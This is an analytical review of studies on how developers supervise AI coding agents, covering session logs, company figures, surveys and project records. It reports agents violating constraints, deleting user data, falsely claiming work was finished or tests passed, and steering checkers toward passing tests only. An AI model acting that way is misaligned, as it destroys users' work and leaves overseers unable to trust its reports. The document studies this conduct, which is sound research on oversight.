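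The April release of SWE-chat had about a third as many sessions as the September version, from 205 repositories, and a coding efficiency of only 44.3%. Tang and colleagues quote its oversight rates as 5% for interruptions and 41% for pushback. The collection changed between releases, with Claude Code's share falling from 85% to 69% and most of the repositories being new, so the differences may not mean that agents' code got much better over the summer or that users became slightly harder to please. Pushback held steady over the months covered by the September version, so the rise from 41% to 46% more likely reflects the new mix of projects than a change in behaviour.

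### What developers complain about

Tang and colleagues looked at what had gone wrong before each complaint. They combined 14,789 sessions that developers had saved with SpecStory, a tool for exporting chat histories, with 5,785 from the April release of SWE-chat, so the two studies' data overlap. About 60% of the 20,574 sessions took place in a code editor with a built-in agent, such as Cursor, and the rest on the command line with agents such as Claude Code.

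GPT-5.4 read each session whole, because a complaint often makes no sense without an instruction from several turns earlier. The researchers shortened long agent turns to fit but kept every human message in full. For each breakdown, the model wrote a short record with quotations and turn numbers. This first pass produced 29,896 candidate episodes, many of them unsound. The model had flagged things the developer accepted without complaint, or recorded work as skipped when the agent might have done it outside the visible log. In a second pass, the same model checked each record against its quotations and kept 16,118, or 53.9%.

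Two experts then reviewed 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% of them genuine. They also read 30 sessions to look for episodes the method had missed, and rated its coverage at 1.77 out of 2. The second pass seems to have removed the right records. When Tang and colleagues loosened its instructions, it kept far more episodes, and 27 of 30 newly accepted ones were false. The method's labels for the type of breakdown matched the experts' in 84% of cases, compared with 72% for its cause and 64% for the severity of the damage.

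The table gives the seven types. The percentages add up to more than 100 because about 30% of episodes have more than one label.

| What the agent did | All | Editor | Command line | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% | Expanded a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misread the developer's intent | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% | Built infinite scrolling when asked for pagination |
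| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% | Declared a feature complete that failed as soon as the developer used it |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% | Added a test that expected the wrong year |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% | Blamed outdated settings for errors in the current code |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% | Changed a slide's format when asked why it looked as it did |
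| Made an error in running a command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% | Used the wrong syntax for the machine's command line |

Explicit constraints are the clearest kind of established practice, and agents broke them in more than a third of all episodes. Some constraints were about code and others were about conduct, such as not marking a task as done until the developer had approved it. Agents sometimes broke a constraint again after repeated pushback. In the worst example Tang and colleagues give, the agent changed a login service's configuration and destroyed existing user data. After the developer complained, the agent proposed changes that would have deleted the data store again.

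The agent in the invented shop session misreported its work when it announced a finished change without having run the tests. In 27.56% of misreporting episodes, the agent also violated a constraint, typically by claiming to have met a condition it hadn't. The table has no row for unwritten conventions. If an agent ignores a team's usual helper function, the mistake might count as misreading intent or writing faulty code, or it might not appear at all if the developer fixes it without comment.

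The most common cause in the study was failure to follow an instruction (36.49%), followed by "cannot determine" (26.85%), an underspecified instruction (15.36%), acting too early (11.11%) and overreaching the task (9.47%). Less common were loss of earlier context (4.30%) and a default habit that overrides the developer's preference (2.44%).

Failure to follow instructions accounts for 73.68% of the cause labels for violated constraints. It is a residual category for cases in which the agent had clearly received an instruction and didn't follow it, so the label does little more than restate the violation. The figure for lost context may be too low, because an instruction that fades while still in the context window would probably be counted as a failure to follow instructions. The logs contain no direct evidence of what the model was taking into account when it went wrong.

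### What a breakdown costs and how it ends

In 90.50% of episodes, the only visible effects were extra effort and lost trust. The developer had to read, explain or check again, but the project was not damaged. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to undo, such as a broken build. The damage was hard to reverse in only 11 of the 16,118 episodes.

Those figures are reassuring about safety, and Tang and colleagues attribute the lack of damage partly to developers who catch problems in time. The figures are less reassuring about the work of supervision, because "effort and trust only" describes the oversight burden itself. The category includes both a ten-second reminder and an afternoon spent on a wrong diagnosis. The study didn't measure how long each episode took, so the total hours of work are unknown. The line between effort and minor damage is also uncertain. When the researchers repeated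 the analysis with a second model, the two models disagreed mainly about where to draw it.

Only 9.33% of episodes had a visible resolution. Others may also have been resolved, because people tend to report failures but move on to a new request without comment when a fix works. Of the 1,504 visible resolutions, 91.49% came after the developer pushed back, 5.52% came from the developer taking over, and 2.99% came from the agent correcting itself.

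An episode enters the data only if the developer complained. When an agent runs the tests, sees a failure and fixes it before reporting back, the data leave out the mistake. This selection nearly guarantees a low rate of self-repair, so the last figure doesn't prove that agents rarely repair their own mistakes. The 91.49% does show that once developers had noticed a problem, they usually had to say something before the agent fixed it.

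### Trouble from one session to the next

A session was more likely to contain a breakdown if the previous session in the same repository had contained at least one. The probability was 0.519, compared with 0.336 after a session without any. One possible explanation is that flawed code from one session misleads the agent in the next.

Differences between projects alone could produce almost exactly the published numbers, without any such influence. Suppose that no session affects the next, and that half of all sessions come from troubled projects, where 62% of sessions contain a breakdown, and half from calm ones, where 20% do. A session with a breakdown then probably belongs to a troubled project, so the chance that the next one contains a breakdown is 0.52. After a clean session, it is 0.34.

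Projects might differ this much for many reasons. Some have tangled code or tests that don't run. Some developers complain readily, while others fix things by hand. Others usually work in long sessions, which leave more chances for at least one breakdown. To separate these factors from a real carry-over effect, researchers would have to compare sessions on similar tasks in the same project that started with and without flawed code.

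When two neighbouring sessions both contained breakdowns, errors in running commands were 4.10 times as likely as usual in the second session if the first had the same type of error. Faulty code was 1.61 times as likely. Command errors often come from lasting facts about the developer's machine, so an agent that uses the wrong syntax today will probably use it again tomorrow unless somebody records the right one. A line in the rule file might prevent these repeats, but the pattern isn't evidence that one error caused the next.

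Within single sessions, faulty code and misreported work appeared together 1.20 times as often as chance would predict. This makes sense, because an agent that misses a fault in its code will also report that the code works. Violated constraints and faulty code appeared together only 0.71 times as often as chance would predict. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that following rules and writing correct code are separate abilities. They may be right, but part of the effect could come from pooling command-line and editor sessions. Constraint violations make up a larger share of episodes on the command line, and faulty code makes up a larger share in editors, so the two would tend to appear in different sessions even if they were unrelated within each setting.

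### Fewer breakdowns, more of them about rules

Between February 2025 and April 2026, breakdowns fell by about 0.8 per 100 human turns each month. Violated constraints and misreported work made up a growing share of them, while the shares of faulty code, wrong diagnoses and overreach shrank.

Both trends can hold at once because the share also depends on how often other breakdowns occur. Suppose 1,000 turns once produced 120 breakdowns, of which 36 (30%) were violated constraints, and 1,000 later turns produce 60 breakdowns, of which 27 (45%) are. There are fewer violations than before, but they make up a larger share of the remaining breakdowns. If breakdowns per turn halve, the share has to more than double before violations per turn rise.

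A shift towards command-line agents could by itself explain part of the overall decline in breakdowns. Command-line sessions became more common during the period, and they had 5.1 breakdowns per 100 human turns, compared with 13.2 in editors. The growing share of violated constraints is better supported, because it is statistically significant within each setting. The growth in misreporting isn't significant in either setting, so it may largely reflect the change in the mix of tools.

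Tests can expose faulty code without anyone reading it, but they seldom reveal that an agent ignored a request to leave a file alone or claimed to have checked something it hadn't. If such failures make up a growing share of the remaining errors, people will have to do a larger share of the work of finding errors, even as errors become rarer.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

The companies that make coding agents see far more sessions than outside researchers do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same months, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled.

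This is the most direct evidence that supervision can become lighter while results improve. But it comes from the company that makes the agent, whose employees know it unusually well, and both the models and the tasks changed. The figure is also an average per session, so it depends on when people end their sessions. A typical customer session has about four turns, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which leaves only three messages after the first. An average of 3.3 interventions therefore suggests that staff sessions run longer, that a few very long sessions raise the average, or that the count includes ordinary steering.

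Customers supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each action in advance and so seldom need to stop the agent midway, while experienced users let it run and step in when something looks wrong.

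That is plausible, but it isn't the only explanation. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and people who reach 750 sessions may always have differed from those who gave up after ten. Counting every interruption as a correction could also overstate the number of corrections considerably. Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and found that in 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help.

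Approving actions one by one is a weak form of checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. Most permission prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate is partly justified. Still, the contrast fits SWE-chat's finding that many interruptions come just as the agent finishes planning. People seem to intervene more readily when the agent shows them a decision about the whole task than when it asks about a single command.

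More skilled users recover more often when a session runs into trouble. In its study of about 400,000 customer sessions, Anthropic had a model rate how well each user understood the task. Among sessions that ran into trouble, such as failed tests or a frustrated user, 15% of those rated "expert" ended in verified success, compared with 4% of those rated "novice". Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. The comparison adjusts for the type and estimated value of the work, but it doesn't count corrections and can't show that good corrections caused the recovery. The model also rated expertise partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round, so the ratings already partly reflect skill at correcting.

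OpenAI's figures concern research rather than ordinary software work. In *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the same assessment, more than half of the successful tasks from the previous six months that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The Rundown AI notes that the company's success charts leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

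Between March and October 2026, the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks and from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. These percentages include failed tasks, whereas the September figure covers only successes, so they aren't directly comparable. For example, if agents completed 35 of 100 tasks alone, as in the October figure for longer tasks, and another 45 with help, 56% of the 80 successes would still have involved an intervention.

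Agents also did much better at some kinds of work than others, succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing software to serve models. TechRadar also reports that work the agents appeared to have completed could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct. A task without an intervention may therefore still require human work after the agent has stopped.

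### Why the counts disagree

The published figures are hard to line up even where they describe similar tools.

| Source | Whose sessions | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | Developers who publish their logs, Claude Code only | Prompts that push back | 45.7% |
| Tang and colleagues | Developers who publish their logs, command line only | Distinct breakdowns | 5.1 per 100 turns |
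| Anthropic | Claude Code customers | Interrupted turns | About 5% to 9%, rising with experience |
| Anthropic | Anthropic staff | Interventions | 3.3 per session |
| eWeek, on OpenAI's data | OpenAI researchers | Successful 4–8 hour tasks with any intervention | Over half |

The top two rows differ most, and differences between developers can't explain much of the gap. About 70% of the command-line sessions in Tang and colleagues' data come from SWE-chat itself, whose April release had a pushback rate of 41%. The two figures therefore differ eightfold even though they come from largely the same logs. Tang and colleagues count a breakdown once, however many messages the developer needed to sort it out, and they require evidence that the agent departed from what the developer asked for or meant. Baumann and colleagues count every message and include changes of direction. A typical breakdown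 seems unlikely to take eight complaints, so much of what the broader count includes is probably steering, added detail or misclassification.

The choice between the broad and narrow rates greatly affects any estimate of the time spent on corrections. SWE-chat sessions average about 13 prompts. At six minutes per correction, the figure used in the earlier examples, the broad rate gives about 36 minutes of correction per session and the narrow rate about 4. The narrow estimate is too low when a breakdown needs several corrections. Pushback that is really steering makes the broad estimate too high. Labelling a sample of sessions by both methods would narrow the range considerably.

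The sources also contradict each other on whether Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted it in 4.5% of turns, while it asked for clarification in about 3%. In 500,000 sessions, Anthropic found that Claude Code asked more often than users interrupted, especially on complex tasks. How often an agent asks matters because a question at the right moment can prevent a correction later.

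Different definitions of asking are probably part of the explanation. Baumann and colleagues illustrate a clarification with Claude Code's question tool, which shows the user a list of options. The whole collection contains 8,601 uses of that tool for about 229,000 prompts, or 3.8%, which is close to their rate. An agent can also end its turn with an ordinary question in the text, which a count based on the tool would miss. Anthropic's list of reasons why Claude stops is broader and includes offering a choice between approaches (35%), gathering test results or other diagnostic information (21%), clarifying a vague request (13%), and requesting passwords or access (12%).

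The mix of tasks must also affect the average rate of questions. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. The difference was similar in SWE-chat, where agents asked questions in 6.8% of turns that began with a request to write or restructure code and 2.7% of those about understanding or testing it. A collection with many small requests will therefore have a low average, even if the agent asks often on difficult ones. The periods also differ, since Anthropic's post appeared in February 2026 and SWE-chat runs to September. The developers in SWE-chat chose to use a new logging tool and publish their work, so they are unlikely to be typical.

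Finally, the companies are reporting on their own products. Anthropic had Claude classify the sessions, and privacy rules prevented its researchers from reading most of them to check. In its February post, Anthropic argues that models can handle more independence than users give them, and in its August post it defends a decision to drop most approval prompts. The companies' numbers may still be right, and their records have the advantage of including sessions that users abandoned. But outsiders can't recount those numbers the way they can recount the 45.7%, by downloading SWE-chat and applying a stricter definition.

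### Early and late in a session

None of these sources reports how the rate of corrections changes over a session. This is a serious gap, because people who say that agents get worse as a session goes on are making a claim about that change.

The only figure that shows change over the course of a session concerns approvals. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work in a practice environment and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. This suggests that supervisors' attention declines during a session, though the testers had no project of their own to protect. If so, the rate of corrections in logs could stay flat, or even fall, while the agent's work deteriorates.

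The public logs could be used to calculate how often corrections occur at each point in a session, since the messages are in order and Tang and colleagues' records include turn numbers. A simple average for each turn would mislead, because easy tasks end after a few turns and the sessions that reach a fortieth turn are almost all difficult or sprawling work. The correction rate might rise in later turns only for that reason. Comparing early and late turns of the same long sessions would remove this problem, but the rate might still rise because developers save the awkward parts of a job for last.

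## What developers say supervision consists of

Researchers have studied the work that session logs miss by interviewing developers, surveying them and watching them work.

### Four forms of oversight

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom used agents daily. They asked what each developer did before, during and after an agent's run and sorted the answers into four forms of oversight.

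The first part of supervision is limiting the agent through settings and standing instructions before giving it a task. One engineering manager kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while others used the default settings. Several developers felt they had little control over how the agent worked, and one couldn't choose the model because another team had set up the agent. Most relied on prompts and made little use of standing instructions.

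In joint planning, the developer and the agent settle the approach before the agent writes the code. When a plan kept missing the point, one developer wrote the core of the solution by hand and gave it to the agent as a guide. Others split the work into pieces small enough to test separately. The hard part is deciding how much detail to give. One participant imagined asking for a route from X to Y with a break at T. The agent would fix the length of the break in the code, while a good engineer would make it adjustable. Spelling everything out avoids such mistakes, but developers can't always tell in advance when explaining will take more effort than the agent saves.

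Monitoring means watching the agent during the run and stopping it if necessary. Participants rarely did more than glance at its progress. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because participants delegated small tasks, which on production code typically took the agent a minute or less. Those who noticed trouble relied on rough signs, such as an unusually long run. One developer found that redirecting an agent didn't get it back on track, so he would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Counting interruptions in a log would miss the work of rewriting the prompt.

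Participants talked most about reviewing code after the agent had written it. One read and approved every line of production code because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing was hard because the code was unfamiliar. One developer spent quite a while on a font-size change because she hadn't written the surrounding code.

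Developers may also have to review the whole change again after each correction, since the agent may have changed something else while fixing the fault. If the first review takes 20 minutes and the agent then needs three corrections, rereading the whole change each time brings the total to 80 minutes, compared with 29 if the developer checks only the corrected parts at three minutes each.

### Shortcuts in review

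With so much to read, participants took shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done and passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries and code for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

All four save time, but each can miss the departures from practice that supervision is supposed to catch. In the invented shop session, the tests passed because the agent had edited an old migration, so a developer who stopped at the test results would have accepted the change. A plan doesn't help if the agent departed from it. A developer who reads everything can still miss a departure. One participant released a feature written in Go, a language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding they "looked legit".

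The survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests that developers often accept code under time pressure. Half of its respondents agreed that they sometimes approved agent code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with what agents produce. Only 38% said they relied on automated tests when reviewing agent code, so treating tests as proof may be less common than the interviews suggest.

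### Waiting, repairs by hand and rule upkeep

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work for about 40 minutes on tasks from their own projects, then asked them to draw diagrams of how they supervised agents. The resulting framework has seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, giving corrective instructions, fixing code by hand, and updating lasting resources such as rule files.

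Developers distinguished waiting from monitoring. One used the waiting time to plan and assign more work, while another sometimes watched YouTube. A log shows no input from the developer in either case, though only the first was working.

Developers who fix the agent's code by hand don't send it a message either. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 experienced developers for 45 minutes each. Nine worked within their own expertise and carefully reviewed every change. When something needed revising, five of the nine prompted the agent and four edited the code themselves. One who prompted wanted to keep everything in the conversation, while one who edited by hand wanted to avoid explaining it all again later. Nine people are too few to establish a general rate, but if the split is at all typical, counts of pushback messages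 miss many corrections.

Park and colleagues also applied their stages to Reddit discussions about coding agents. In 30 threads, they marked 1,114 passages about supervision. A third were about review, 21% about maintaining rule files and similar resources, and 18% about planning. Only 11% were about corrective instructions to the agent, the part of supervision that logs capture best. These shares don't measure time spent, because people post about what interests or annoys them and the researchers had selected threads rich in such passages. They do suggest that a count of correction messages covers a small part of what developers regard as supervision.

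### Developers under observation

Some of these accounts can be checked by watching developers work. For *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers use the agent in the Cursor code editor in early 2025. The developers worked on 33 open issues, such as bugs and feature requests, in open-source projects they had already contributed to. Sessions lasted about an hour, and most participants had never used a coding agent. They dropped four issues for outside reasons and resolved 16 of the other 29.

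Participants watched the agent work after 84% of their 269 prompts and stopped it early in 11%. They watched far more than Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees described doing. The setting probably explains much of the difference, since these developers were new to the tool, had a researcher watching them and had no other work to do. Some avoided editing while the agent ran. One who did edit during a run found that the agent had duplicated part of the fix.

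Developers who divided an issue into steps used an average of 11 prompts per issue and succeeded on 83% of their issues, while those who handed over the whole issue at once used 7 prompts and succeeded on 38%. Each percentage covers at most 18 issues, and the developers chose their own approach, so the difference may partly reflect the issues or the people. Still, it is a reason not to treat every extra prompt as a failure of the agent. A team that tried to minimise prompts might push its developers towards the less successful approach.

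Some of the agent's departures were obvious. It made changes after 38% of the prompts that hadn't asked for any code changes. Once, it ran new tests without being asked and deleted the test log that the developer was reading. The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model several generations old, so its success rates are weak evidence about current agents, though developers' habits may have changed less.

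### Why developers step in

The most recent figures on reasons for intervening come from *From Delegation to Action Approval*, which asked developers in August and September 2026 about their past month or most recent typical month. The researchers recruited through social media, referrals and the survey platform Prolific. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing, among others, duplicates and those that failed attention checks or were completed implausibly fast. Half the respondents used agents daily, and 64% lived in the United States.

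In all, 57% said that they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Respondents could choose several reasons for intervening.

| Reason for intervening | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than the developer had requested | 51% |
| It was about to modify files it should not touch | 35% |
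| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

The three most common reasons concern whether the agent is doing the right job, and the two about imminent damage are much less common. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of risky action, such as running privileged commands or reading sensitive files, without close review.

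Each percentage is the share of developers who reported a reason for intervening, not the share of interventions made for that reason. If every developer corrected ten misunderstandings and stopped one risky command in a month, both reasons would be reported by 100% of developers, although misunderstandings would account for 91% of the interventions.

The autonomy developers report granting agents also varies more with the developer than with the activity. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained 2.1%. A team's intervention rate may therefore reflect its members' habits as well as the quality of its agent.

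### When developers want the agent to ask

The check-ins that developers in the same survey most often wanted included one before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code (65%) and a pause when instructions were ambiguous (57%). Past problems with agents seem to shape these preferences. Among developers who had intervened because an agent used too much time or money, 63% wanted it to check in when it used more than expected, compared with 20% of the others. Among those who had intervened because an agent misunderstood a task, 66% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous, compared with 40% of the others.

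In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users before designing an agent that adjusts how often it asks, and found a similar preference for selective check-ins. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The paper also cites a study of 48 people in which 81% preferred checkpoints along the way to a single confirmation at the end.

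The 21 users' most common fears were subtle bugs that pass review (13 users), losing their own understanding of the codebase (12), security vulnerabilities (10), and outdated or incorrect context (9). Milestone check-ins could help developers keep up with the code, but a bug that passes a full review could easily pass a check-in too. An agent can pause over an ambiguous instruction only if it recognises the ambiguity, so one that has confidently misread a request will carry on.

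### What self-report can establish

Interviews and surveys are good evidence of what kinds of work developers do, why they do it and what they would prefer. Developers can explain, for instance, why they repair code by hand or abandon a conversation, which is hard to infer from a transcript.

Self-report is much weaker evidence of how long things take and how often they happen. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites a trial in which experienced open-source developers believed that AI tools had sped them up, when in fact they took 19% longer with the tools. If developers can be wrong about whether a tool saves or costs them time overall, their estimates of the minutes they spend on corrections deserve little trust.

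The samples also limit what the answers can show. Twelve of Dhanorkar and colleagues' 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the three researchers. Most of the interviewees gave agents small tasks, so their account of monitoring may not hold for agents that run for hours. The survey included only current users, so it missed anyone who had given up on agents because supervising them was too much work. Thirteen of Shukla and colleagues' respondents feared bugs that pass review, but they couldn't have said how many had, because no questionnaire can count errors that nobody noticed.

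### Stated reasons and logged causes

Developers' stated reasons for intervening partly match the breakdowns that Tang and colleagues found in session logs. Misunderstanding is the most common reason in the survey and the second most common breakdown in the logs. However, half of developers gave the agent doing too much as a reason for intervening, but this accounts for only a tenth of logged breakdowns. Much of that gap may come from labelling. When an agent expanded a minimal database change into a full migration, Tang and colleagues classed it as a violated constraint, but the developer might well have said that the agent changed more than requested.

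A developer who is watching can stop an agent that is changing too many files, but a false claim of success usually appears only when the agent has finished. In the survey, 41% of respondents often saw agents claim to be finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

The two kinds of evidence also differ on who is at fault. One of Park and colleagues' participants said that most corrections were needed because the participant had failed to communicate something. In the logs, the model used to label causes attributed only 15% of breakdowns to an underspecified instruction and 36% to a failure to follow instructions. Developers know what they meant to say but left out, which can't be seen in a transcript. They may also be too quick to excuse the agent, especially if they have forgotten giving the instruction several turns earlier.

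The disagreement is sharpest over long sessions. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees said that after 30 minutes or an hour the agent started doing things he hadn't asked for. A Reddit user quoted by Park and colleagues described "scope drift over long sessions", in which the agent built on its own earlier assumptions from one fix to the next. Yet only about 4% of breakdowns in the logs were attributed to lost context. This may be partly because developers restart without complaining, which doesn't count as a breakdown in Tang and colleagues' data. In the survey, 37% said they often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused. Developers may also blame the length of a session for trouble caused by a hard task.

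## How corrections accumulated in single projects

A few developers have recorded entire projects that they built with coding agents. These records cover weeks or months, so they can show how supervision changes as a project grows. Their main weakness is that each describes one way of working, and the person who supervised the agents usually also counted the corrections.

### A modelling tool built in ten weeks

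In *Building a Process-Modeling Tool using Agentic AI*, Amyot (2026) counted the human turns in the sessions that produced PM4Py-UCM, a program that draws diagrams of an organisation's processes from logs of its activity. Amyot has three decades of experience in this kind of modelling and built almost all of the program with Claude Code between May and July 2026. The 18 sessions contained 317 substantive human turns. A language model labelled each turn in the context of the surrounding turns, and Amyot reviewed a random sample of the labels.

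Requests to fix something were the most common kind, with 107 turns (33.8%), compared with 47 (14.8%) for new features. A separate label marked 57 turns (18.0%) as correcting an agent mistake. Some turns fall in both groups, but at least 50 of the fix requests were not marked as correcting an agent mistake. Some of these may have asked to change a layout that matched the original request but looked wrong on screen.

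The 18% lies between the two rates from public session logs, 46 pushback messages and 5 breakdowns per 100 turns. This is roughly where it should be, because Amyot's label is narrower than pushback in requiring a mistake, but broader than breakdowns in counting every message about that mistake. Amyot warns that unclear instructions may have led to some of the 57 corrections.

The sessions took about 65 active hours, which gives 0.9 corrections per active hour, or one every 68 minutes. At the six minutes per correction used in earlier examples, corrections would have taken 5.7 hours, or 9% of the active time. The counts of hours and corrections are both too low, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 0.9. Amyot added up the gaps between recorded events but left out any longer than ten minutes, so a quarter of an hour spent reading code isn't counted. The transcripts also don't include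 mistakes that Amyot fixed by hand or testing outside the chat.

Corrections were most common where correctness depended on something outside the project. They made up 16 of the 38 turns about executable scenarios and 5 of the 6 about exporting files to jUCMNav, the main editor for these diagrams. Only 2 of the 22 turns about mining and filtering data were corrections, and none of the 36 about releases and documentation. An exported file with a misplaced condition opens without an error message and then runs the wrong scenario. A supervisor who knew less about the diagrams would probably have corrected fewer of the mistakes.

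The mix of work changed over the project. Work on the core program surged in the first week and again in mid-July, when Amyot added dashboards and comparisons between related models. Consistency work, such as asking the agent to update the documentation, notebooks and save format to match a change, peaked during the July surge and made up 9.8% of turns overall. Amyot found that agents do this work well when asked but rarely start it themselves, so a developer has more to remember as the project gains documents and features. Amyot draws no conclusion about whether the share of corrections rose or fell. Any trend would be hard to interpret because the project used three generations of models in ten weeks.

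### Six translations with 29 interventions

*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a project with far less human involvement. Its system, Reboot, translated six interpreters from C to Rust, a language whose safe subset prevents common memory errors. An interpreter is a program that runs code written in another language, such as JavaScript. The agents worked for about 291 hours in total. A person intervened 29 times for roughly five minutes each, or about 145 minutes in all.

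Part of the reason is that the original C program already defines what the translation should do, and a test suite checks whether it does. Reboot also divides the work into small steps. It removes features from the C program until only a minimal version remains, translates that version, then restores the features one or a few at a time. At each step, some agents test and review the work of others, and a manager agent sends faulty work back.

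When the manager agent asks for help, the request goes first to a delegate agent, and a person becomes involved only if the delegate does not settle it. The delegate settled 96 of the 125 requests. Many of them were routine, such as a wrongly formatted message or a temporary failure of the model service. The remaining 29 requests are the interventions counted here, and the count leaves out any time spent watching the agents.

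The count also leaves out the work of building the system. Reboot contains about 30 files of instructions for its agents, 6,000 lines of control code and another 5,000 lines of supporting scripts. The researchers also wrote extra tests for programs that had too few. They don't say how long this took. If it took one 40-hour week, set-up would come to 400 minutes for each of the six programs, compared with 24 minutes of interventions.

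All six translations passed every test available to the system, but they failed 276 of the 1,096 further tests that the researchers had kept hidden. The 145 minutes don't include any time for repairing those faults.

Wang and colleagues sort the interventions by purpose:

| Purpose | Interventions |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the task | 10 |
| Clarifying the workflow | 7 |
| Correcting agent misbehaviour | 6 |
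| Making a design decision | 3 |
| Dealing with a technical failure | 3 |

Only six messages count as corrections of misbehaviour in this scheme, but the detailed log contains others that a faultless agent would not have needed. One "task clarification" answered an agent that had claimed success with 57 of 191 tests failing, another answered a claim of success with 7 of 107 failing, and a third answered a claim that test coverage had improved when the figures hadn't changed. One "design decision" followed a report of completed improvements that had left four forbidden blocks of unsafe code in place. Adding these four messages brings the number of corrections to at least ten.

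The person also had to repeat instructions. In the largest program, seven of the 11 interventions told the manager agent that there was no limit on time or attempts. Reboot creates a new manager for each step, which explains most of the repetition without assuming that managers lost track of the instruction. In another program, four of the eight interventions came during a single step, and two of them told the same manager to reread its instructions and follow them. These interventions may have clustered because corrections led to further corrections, or because the step was unusually hard.

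A low number of interventions can accompany a poor result, as a trial without the gradual removal of features showed. For the five programs that the system finished both with and without this step, interventions rose from 18 to 39 without it, and every translation passed fewer of the hidden tests. Both attempts at the largest program failed. In one, nobody intervened, and the result passed 13% of the visible tests. The translating agent had at first run the original C program instead of translating it. In the other, the manager told the checking agents to look only at tests that already passed.

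### A ledger of 118 failures

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) examines whether failures return after somebody has fixed them. The study covers six weeks, from 4 September to 15 October 2026, in a repository that three agent tools edited daily. The repository held mostly personal documents, such as job applications, language notes and deadlines, along with small scripts. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's policy was to record every agent failure that might recur, together with its fix.

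The resulting ledger contains 118 failures. After the fix, the same kind of failure returned in 39 cases and did not return in 8. The outcome of the other 71 is unknown. Dividing 39 by the 47 known outcomes gives a recurrence rate of 83%, but this is not a fair estimate because a failure counted as recurring as soon as it returned, and as not recurring only after at least seven days without a repeat. For 53 of the unknown cases, the study ended before those seven days had passed. For the other 18, the records contained no evidence either way.

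Leaving out failures with unknown outcomes can greatly inflate the recurrence rate. Suppose a developer fixes 100 failures three days before a study ends, and 20 return in that time. Under the same rules, those 20 would count as recurring and the other 80 as unknown. The rate among known outcomes would be 100%, although only a fifth of the failures had returned. The ledger's true rate could be anywhere from 33%, if none of the unknown failures returned, to 93%, if all of them did. Calculating a fair rate would require following every failure for the same length of time.

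Even a fair rate wouldn't show how well rules work, because the fix added or changed a written rule in only 23 of the 118 cases. In another 38, the fix used code, such as a hook or an automatic check. In the remaining 57, it only corrected the affected document or record, which does nothing to prevent another failure of the same kind.

The largest group, with 48 failures, was stale documentation: statements that had been true until something else in the repository changed. On 24 September, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a check for files that need to change together. Outdated counts of scripts and skills (instruction files that an agent loads when a task needs them) then led to new checks on 3 October. References to retired scripts turned up next, and he fixed them on 9 October. On 14 October he added a reminder that runs after edits, and two audits by language models found another 38 stale statements.

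Each check stopped only the pattern it was written for. The sequence doesn't show that the checks caused the new problems, because renaming a script or adding a skill can also make a sentence elsewhere untrue. It also doesn't show that staleness was getting worse, since the 38 statements (recorded in the ledger as 35 failures) were all found on one day because someone looked harder.

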